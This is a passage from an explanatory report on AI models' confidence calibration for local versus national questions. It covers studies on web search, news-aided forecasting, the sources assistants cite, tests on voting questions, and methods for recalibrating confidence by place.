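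With web search, the share of false claims that GPT-4o judged correctly rose from 38% to 70%, but the share of true claims it judged correctly fell from 87% to 67%. Wrong verdicts on true claims rose from 4 to 24 out of 165.

Yao and colleagues traced 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant search results, 27 to bad reasoning and 10 to searches that returned nothing. GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of the 114 claims for which the search returned nothing, and 64 of those verdicts (86%) were right. The researchers suggest that the empty results prompted the model to guess that the claim was false. That guess works well in this test because 76% of the claims were false, but it would do much worse on real local events that nobody had reported online.

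The results with search are not split by place. But without search, GPT-4o declined to judge local claims far more often than other claims, so many of the new verdicts were probably on local claims. If so, those verdicts account for a good part of the new errors.

Search lowered abstention in one study and raised it in the other. GPT-4o abstained on 45% of the news claims without search and on 16% with it, while the models in LocalBench went from answering every non-numerical question to declining 7% to 8% of them. A tester can't assume that search will make a model abstain more or less often, because the effect depends partly on how often the model abstained without it.

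### News articles and forecasts

Nemkova's models mostly did worse at forecasting conflict when she added event counts to the prompt. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, added news instead. They took 150 yes-or-no questions from forecasting platforms, 25 on each of six subjects, covering January to July 2025. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet forecast each one both without news and with up to ten news extracts from before the question was posted. The table gives the four models' average without news and then with it.

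| Subject | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 63% → 49% | 0.27 → 0.31 | 0.21 → 0.30 |
| Finance | 47% → 59% | 0.31 → 0.29 | 0.27 → 0.24 |
| Geopolitics | 85% → 80% | 0.25 → 0.26 | 0.26 → 0.33 |
| Politics | 67% → 68% | 0.27 → 0.27 | 0.28 → 0.26 |
| Sports | 52% → 59% | 0.32 → 0.24 | 0.33 → 0.25 |
| Technology | 68% → 58% | 0.30 → 0.32 | 0.33 → 0.40 |
| All six | 64% → 62% | 0.29 → 0.28 | 0.28 → 0.30 |

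News helped with finance and sports, hurt with entertainment and technology, and made almost no difference overall. The changes within each subject are uncertain because each model answered only 25 questions per subject, so a single question changes its accuracy by four points. With so few answers, even a perfectly calibrated model would often have an ECE between 0.1 and 0.2.

The calibration figures also have a more serious problem. Without news, GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of the geopolitical questions but had a Brier score of 0.40, which is too high if its probabilities agreed with its answers. If it had given yes a probability of at least 50% whenever it answered yes and at most 50% whenever it answered no, each right answer would have added at most 0.25 to the total and each wrong one at most 1, so the average could not have exceeded 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34.

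The likely cause is that the prompt asked for an answer and a "confidence" without saying whether this meant the chance of a yes or the chance of being right. A model that correctly answers no with 85% confidence has a squared error of 0.02 if the number is read as its chance of being right, but 0.72 if it is read as the chance of a yes. The accuracy figures don't have this problem, so they are better evidence of the news's effect.

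In two cases, reading the news led a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Without news, a model correctly predicted that tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June, but it changed its answer after reading that an increase was likely. A model also correctly predicted without news that applications for MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. With news, it took MATS to be the Mid-America Trucking Show, which dominated the search results, and answered no. A small town that shares its name with a famous one could cause the same mistake.

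Karkar and Chopra sorted their questions by subject, not place. They removed almost everything local by dropping questions with little trading and treating "hyper-localized" ones as noise. Many of these were personal bets, such as whether a user would stay active on the platform, but the filters would probably have removed a question about the Watertown budget too.

### Which sources assistants use

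The most direct evidence on local questions comes from a test by Searchable, a company that specialises in visibility in AI search and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Waugh (2026) reports the test in *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources*, an article for the trade publication Press Gazette. Searchable asked five assistants 20 questions about each of 100 UK towns and cities, on subjects such as crime, planning, roads and council decisions. The test used 30,000 prompts, so Searchable presumably put each question to each assistant three times.

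ChatGPT used council or government sources for 81.3% of questions and local news for 0.9%. Wales Online, in 18th place, was the only local title among its 20 most cited news sources. On crime questions, police websites appeared in 95.9% of answers.

Waugh also reports that ChatGPT cited local newspapers 21.2% of the time and national ones 18.8%. The 21.2% and the 0.9% can't be shares of the same thing, and Waugh doesn't say what either is a share of. The 81.3% and 0.9% may apply only to questions about councils, because they appear in that context. Either way, the test recorded sources but not whether the answers were right.

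Official sources could help or hurt calibration, depending on the question. A council's website is the best source for the date of its next meeting but a poor one for whether residents think the council mishandled a road closure. A model that read only the website might be equally confident in both answers. Testers should therefore label local questions by whether an official body has an interest in the answer.

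Research on other countries measures whether sources are domestic, which is less strict than measuring whether they are local. Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, wrote questions about 1,901 news events in nine countries and sent them to three search engines and four models with web search. When the question was in the local language and came from the country, 41.3% of the news outlets that the search engines returned were domestic. The models' shares were lower by 3.6 percentage points for GPT-4o mini and 11.6 for Perplexity's model.

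The share of domestic sources varied widely by country. Only Brazil and Argentina averaged above 50% across all systems, and countries with more registered websites tended to have higher shares. The share of local sources must be lower, because a São Paulo newspaper counts as domestic for an event in an Amazonian village. The comparison between models is imperfect because Kerche and colleagues counted only the pages GPT-4o mini cited but every page the other models retrieved.

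The prompt can affect which country's sources appear. In the University of Sydney's *AI sidelines Australian journalism, new study finds* (2026), only about a fifth of 434 news summaries that Microsoft's Copilot gave an Australian user linked to Australian media. But the prompts asked for things such as the top global news stories, so foreign sources were often appropriate. *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026) found that Google's AI summaries cited many more local sources when the same health questions were asked in the country's main language instead of English. The local share reached 57.5% in Japan and 36.4% in South Korea. Switching the language of a local question may therefore change the evidence as well as the model's reading of it.

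### Voting questions in the 2026 midterms

The November 2026 US elections prompted several tests of newer assistants. Most of the test questions were regional because states set most voting rules.

de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, put 15 questions about voting in each of ten states to six assistants with search switched on. Of the 900 answers in English, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% left out something a voter needed, 6% were outdated and 6% were wrong. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while the other four ranged from 61% to 66%. In Spanish, the overall share fell to 55%.

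The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which ran the test, chose states with recent rule changes and disputes, so the error rate is probably higher than in the country as a whole. The test had no national questions for comparison, and some of the errors concerned national facts, such as when Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. De la Fuente and colleagues also found no clear link between the sources an assistant cited and its accuracy. GPT-5.5 and Gemini did about equally well with very different numbers and kinds of citations, which is a reason not to treat the UK figures on sources as a measure of answer quality.

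Assistants also don't always favor official sources. The States United Democracy Center, a US group that works with state officials, reported in *AI and Elections* (2026) that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to their state's election website less than half the time.

In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (*Washington Post*, 2026), Schaul and Duncan asked six chatbots for guides to the races at addresses in every US county. Of more than 3,000 guides, 48% didn't say which congressional district the address was in, about 41% named the right district, and about 11% named the wrong one (22% of those that named a district).

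ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity named the wrong district least often, but only because they usually didn't name one. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ named the wrong district for more than a fifth of addresses. As in the tests without search, ranking the assistants only by wrong answers would favor those that answered least often.

The chatbots usually warned that the guide might contain errors, often below a long and partly wrong answer. If the same warning appears under right and wrong answers, readers can't use it to decide which to trust.

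ChatGPT put an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district after citing a small website that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The man who runs the site described himself to the *Post* as "just a guy with a laptop". There can be so little online about a rural county that a single bad page is the top result, whereas a false statement about a presidential candidate would compete with thousands of correct pages.

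### Testing calibration with search on

None of these tests compared stated confidence on matched local and national questions with search. A tester could do so by asking each question of a matched pair twice, once with search and once without, and requesting a probability after every answer. In terms of overconfidence, the effect of search on the gap between places is

effect = (local − national, with search) − (local − national, without search)

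A positive result means that search widened the gap. If adding search lowers overconfidence from 0.30 to 0.20 on local questions and from 0.05 to 0.02 on national ones, the model is better calibrated on both, and the gap narrows by 0.07, from 0.25 to 0.18.

A third condition, in which the tester supplies the page that contains the answer, would help locate the cause of the gap. If the gap then disappears, the search caused it, and if it remains, the model is misjudging what it reads.

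The tester should also save the query, results and date of each search, because pages can change or vanish between runs. For example, the owner of the Georgia website corrected his error after the *Post* contacted him, so the same model might have answered that question differently a week later.

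## Recalibrating by place

A tester who finds that a model is overconfident about towns usually can't retrain it, but can recalibrate it by adjusting its probabilities with a rule fitted on questions whose answers are already known. If the model's past answers at 90% confidence were right 60% of the time, the rule changes 90% to 60%.

### Two simple corrections

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both work on the log-odds of a confidence c:

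logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c))

This is 0 at 50%, 0.41 at 60% and 2.20 at 90%. For a model that states one number per answer, the corrections are:

- Temperature scaling: new confidence = σ(logit(c) / T)
- Platt scaling: new confidence = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

Temperature scaling is therefore Platt scaling with b = 0 and a = 1/T. Fitting either one takes four steps:

1. Collect questions the model has answered and mark each answer right or wrong. Keep these questions separate from the ones that will test the correction.
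2. Pick a value for T, or for a and b, and calculate the new confidence in every answer.
3. Calculate the average of −ln(q), where q is the new confidence if the answer was right and 1 minus the new confidence if it was wrong. This penalises confident mistakes heavily.
4. Repeat with other values, keep those with the lowest average, and apply them to new questions.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that temperature scaling often did better than more elaborate methods. It cut one image classifier's expected calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%.

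Neither correction adds knowledge to a model. If it named the wrong mayor of Anna at 90% confidence, it will name the same wrong mayor at 60% after correction. As long as a is positive, the ranking of answers by confidence doesn't change either, so the AUROC on any one set stays the same. Adding knowledge takes something like the further training in Basque, which raised accuracy on local questions.

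The next table applies both corrections to the worked example from the section on measuring confidence. Answers at 90% confidence were right 87.5% of the time on national questions and 60% on local ones. Answers at 60% confidence were right 62.5% of the time on national questions and 30% on local ones.

| Questions used for fitting | T | Temperature scaling: 90% and 60% become | Platt scaling: 90% and 60% become |
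|---|---|---|---|
| 200 national | 1.1 | 88% and 59% | 87.5% and 62.5% |
| 200 local | 9.0 | 56% and 51% | 60% and 30% |
| All 400 | 2.2 | 73% and 55% | 75% and 44% |

Platt scaling matches confidence to the share of right answers exactly because it has two parameters and the model's answers have only two confidence levels. Temperature scaling can't do this because dividing the log-odds by a positive number never moves a confidence across 50%. Local answers with 60% confidence are right only 30% of the time, but temperature scaling lowers their confidence only to 51%, and the local ECE is still 0.125.

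In this example, the national and local Platt fits have similar values of a (0.80 and 0.70) but very different values of b (0.19 and −1.13), so the two places mainly need different shifts in confidence.

### One correction for all places

Guo and colleagues assume that the questions used to fit a correction come from the same distribution as the questions it is later applied to. A correction fitted only on the national questions breaks that assumption when a user asks about a town. This correction would barely change the two confidence levels, and the local ECE would stay at 0.30.

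Fitting one correction on all 400 answers brings the overall ECE to zero but leaves both sets miscalibrated. Of the 220 answers given 90% confidence, 165 were right, so 90% becomes 75%. Of the 180 given 60%, 80 were right, so 60% becomes 44%.

| | No correction | One for all places | One per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, all questions | 0.153 | 0 | 0 |
| ECE, national | 0.025 | 0.147 | 0 |
| ECE, local | 0.300 | 0.147 | 0 |
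| Brier score, national | 0.160 | 0.182 | 0.159 |
| Brier score, local | 0.315 | 0.247 | 0.225 |

After the shared correction, national answers are underconfident by 0.147 on average, and local ones are overconfident by the same amount. The correction helps people who ask about towns but hurts people who ask about national matters.

### What a separate correction costs

The zeros in the last column understate the error on new questions, because the table scores each correction on the same answers used to fit it. On new questions, a local correction fitted on n answers would be off by roughly 0.54/√n in this example, which is 0.04 with 200 answers and 0.12 with 20. With about 13 answers it would be off by 0.15, no better than the shared correction. If the shared correction were off by only 0.05, a place would need about 115 answers of its own before a separate correction was worth fitting.

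Experiments also show that recalibrating on small samples can make calibration worse. Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, fitted a temperature to 20 marked answers for each of many mixtures of subjects. This raised the average ECE in all three combinations of model and question set, for example from 0.063 to 0.079. The models were already fairly well calibrated, so there was little to gain.

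Guaranteeing calibration takes far more data than roughly improving it. Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, calculate that a tester with 1,000 marked answers needs about 300 in every confidence group to be fairly sure that each group is within 10 points of the truth. Two places with two confidence groups each would need 1,200 answers, and 50 places would need at least 30,000.

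When a place has very few questions, the model may answer all of them correctly by chance. A model that is right 60% of the time about a town has an 8% chance of getting five out of five right. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, point out that when every answer is correct, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which makes the model completely certain of everything. As one safeguard, they suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, so that the correction can never raise confidence.

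The local answers that testers grade may not be typical. Testers can most easily check questions whose answers are online, and the model probably knows those best. A correction fitted to them would then be too mild for questions that can be answered only by calling the town hall.

### Places that overlap

When every question belongs to only one group, the tester can simply split the data and calibrate each part separately, as *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) notes. But a question about the Watertown council belongs to several groups, including Watertown, Massachusetts, small cities and local politics, and the corrections for those groups may differ.

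Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires confidence to match accuracy within every group on a chosen list, even when the groups overlap. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) applied it to language models in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*.

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, describe a common procedure:

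1. For every combination of group and confidence level, find the gap between confidence and accuracy.
2. Square the gap and multiply it by the share of all answers in that combination.
3. Take the combination with the highest result and replace its confidence with its accuracy.
4. Repeat until the error in every group is below a set tolerance.

In the worked example, miscalibration in local answers at 60% confidence adds 100/400 × 0.30² = 0.0225 to the overall Brier score, and miscalibration in local answers at 90% adds the same amount. For national answers at 90%, it adds only 0.0002. Correcting both groups of local answers lowers the overall score from 0.238 to 0.193.

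The order of the corrections matters. If the procedure starts with the answers at 90%, it moves them to 60%, where there are already other local answers. It then treats all 200 answers as one combination and gives them 45%. The local answers are calibrated, but their confidence no longer separates the better ones from the worse ones.

Fedorova and colleagues tested the procedure on answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to four sets of questions. The table shows Brier scores on questions not used for fitting.

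| Question set | No correction | One for all topics | By topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.233 | 0.137 | 0.127 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 0.359 | 0.184 | 0.163 |
| TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.209 | 0.185 |
| PopQA (famous and obscure subjects) | 0.382 | 0.148 | 0.114 |

Applying a single correction to all topics brought most of the improvement, and correcting each topic separately lowered the score by a further 7% to 23%. These results are for topics, so the gain from correcting by place could be larger or smaller.

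The study also grouped answers by features of the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty. In one set of computer security answers, average confidence (76%) nearly matched accuracy (75%). But accuracy was 50% when the model had considered several plausible answers in its reasoning and 91% when it had not. Correcting confidence by these features also improved calibration within topics, although the correction did not use topic information. If the same holds for places, correcting for uncertainty expressed in the reasoning could improve calibration for a town with no graded questions.

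### Borrowing from other places

Partial pooling is a compromise between one correction for everywhere and one for each place. In a simple version, the estimate for a place is a weighted average:

estimate = w × (the place's own share right) + (1 − w) × (the average share right in similar places)

w = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of marked answers from the place, and k is the variance of a single answer divided by the variance between places. Suppose local answers at 90% confidence are right 60% of the time on average, and true accuracy varies between towns with a standard deviation of 10 points. Then k = 0.24 / 0.01 = 24. If a town has six such answers, two of them right, w is 0.2 and the estimate is 0.2 × 33% + 0.8 × 60%, or about 55%. With 96 answers, w would be 0.8, so the town's own record would get most of the weight.

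Manggala and colleagues did this with a regression in which each group has its own adjustments:

chance of a right answer = σ(B₀ + U + (B₁ + V) × confidence)

All groups share B₀ and B₁, but each has its own U and V, which the regression pulls toward zero when the group has few answers. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (2020) used similar sharing to compare a classifier's accuracy across groups of people.

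Manggala and colleagues tested their method on two open models, using MMLU questions grouped by similarity. The average error within groups was 0.53 to 0.64 with no correction, 0.17 to 0.23 when each group had its own correction, and 0.15 to 0.18 with partial pooling. A version that first fitted one curve for all groups did almost as well, at 0.16 to 0.18, so letting the curve vary by group added little.

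The choice of similar places matters most where data are scarcest. If the tester pulled the town's estimate toward the 75% average for all questions instead of the local 60%, the estimate would be 67% instead of 55%. Thinly covered places tend to have the fewest marked answers, so pooling them with well-covered ones would leave confidence too high where it is most inflated.

### Conflict reports from Nigeria and Cameroon

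Muki and Owolabi (2026) provide the best real example of recalibration by place in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, which compares two countries. They gave models descriptions of 1,000 events from each country, taken from ACLED records for 2020 to 2024. The models sorted each event into one of six categories, such as battles, protests or violence against civilians, and stated probabilities. The recalibration covered four small open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters: Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Mistral and OLMo 2.

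Temperature scaling lowered the Brier scores by less than 0.001 on average, possibly because it can't change a stated probability of exactly 100%. Isotonic regression, which fits a series of steps that never go down as confidence rises, cut the scores by an average of 17.2% in Nigeria and 27.7% in Cameroon. The fitted steps differed by country. In Cameroon, for example, every probability below 80% from Llama became 15%.

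The larger cut in Cameroon is weak evidence that confidence is more inflated for less covered places. The events came with descriptions, so the test mostly measured reading and sorting, not recall. The mix of events also differed: battles outnumbered attacks on civilians in Nigeria but were slightly fewer in Cameroon. Neither set separates local events from national ones.

Muki and Owolabi don't say which events they used to fit the steps. The accuracies in their test of cut-offs are all multiples of half a point and differ from those on the full 1,000 events, which would be consistent with a held-out set of 200 events per country. With a set that size, an accuracy of 80% could be off by about 6 points.

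### Cut-offs for answering, searching and abstaining

Many systems use confidence to decide whether to answer from memory, search the web or decline. Suppose a wrong answer is five times as bad for the user as waiting for a search, and a search always finds the right answer. The system should then answer from memory when 5 × (1 − c) is less than 1, where c is its confidence, so the cut-off is 80%. In the worked example, that cut-off works well on national questions.

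| Correction | National answers given from memory | Of which wrong | Local answers given from memory | Of which wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 15 (12.5%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| One for all places | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| One per place | 120 | 15 (12.5%) | 0 | – |

Without a correction, 40 wrong local answers pass the cut-off. These are as bad for users as 200 searches, but searching for all 100 answers would have taken only 100. The shared correction lowers the confidence of every answer to 75% or less, so the system searches even for national answers it could have given safely. With separate corrections, it answers the national questions it is more likely to get right from memory and searches for the rest.

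The same cut-off gave very different results in the two West African countries. The table shows the share of events on which each model's top probability was at least 0.9, and how often the model was right on those events. Gemma's and Mistral's figures are after isotonic regression, Llama's are after temperature scaling, and OLMo's are uncorrected.

| Model | Nigeria: events kept | Nigeria: right | Cameroon: events kept | Cameroon: right |
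|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 39% | 93.5% | 28% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84% | 88.8% | 64% | 69.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 56% | 94.6% | 53% | 81.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 51% | 89.2% | 45% | 77.7% |

Accuracy above the cut-off was 12 to 20 points lower in Cameroon. When their corrected probability was at least 90%, Gemma and Mistral were right only about 80% of the time there, so isotonic regression had not removed all of their overconfidence.

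Li and colleagues found a similar problem with subjects and languages. They looked for a confidence cut-off above which 90% of answers would be right. A single cut-off met that target in only 55% to 64% of the mixtures they tested. They then trained a small model to predict the right cut-off for each mixture from 20 unlabelled questions, and the predicted cut-offs met the target in 75% to 89% of mixtures. The approach might suit places, because unlabelled questions about a town are easy to collect.

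The cut-off should also depend on how well search works. If a search gives a right answer with probability s, answering from memory costs less when

c > s − (cost of a search / cost of a wrong answer)

In the earlier search example, a model with search was right on 84% of national questions and 54% of local ones. With the same costs as before, the model would search when its confidence was below 64% on national questions and below 34% on local ones. After a separate correction for local questions, it would answer them from memory at 60% confidence and search at 30%. An answer from memory at 60% has the same expected cost as two searches, so if calling the town hall is less trouble for the user than that, the system should decline to answer and give the phone number.

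### What to publish

A report on calibration by place should let readers check whether a difference comes from the model's confidence or from the questions. It should include:

- **Scores for each place or group of places.** Accuracy, ECE, Brier score and AUROC need 95% intervals and the number of questions behind them. If some places have too few questions for a score of their own, the report should name them and say how it grouped them.
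- **Base rates.** For forecasts, this is the share of events that happened in each place. For factual questions, it is the score of the best constant guess.
- **Abstention rates by place.** The report should say whether it counts abstentions as wrong, and give accuracy both on all questions and on those the model answered.
- **The source of the questions.** Readers need the outlets or databases, the dates and languages, the definition of a local question, and the number of questions discarded and why.
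- **Any correction.** The report should state the method and which questions the tester used to fit it, with scores before and after on different questions.
- **Results at the cut-off.** If the system declines or searches below some confidence, the report should give the share of questions it answered from memory in each place and the share of those answers that were wrong.
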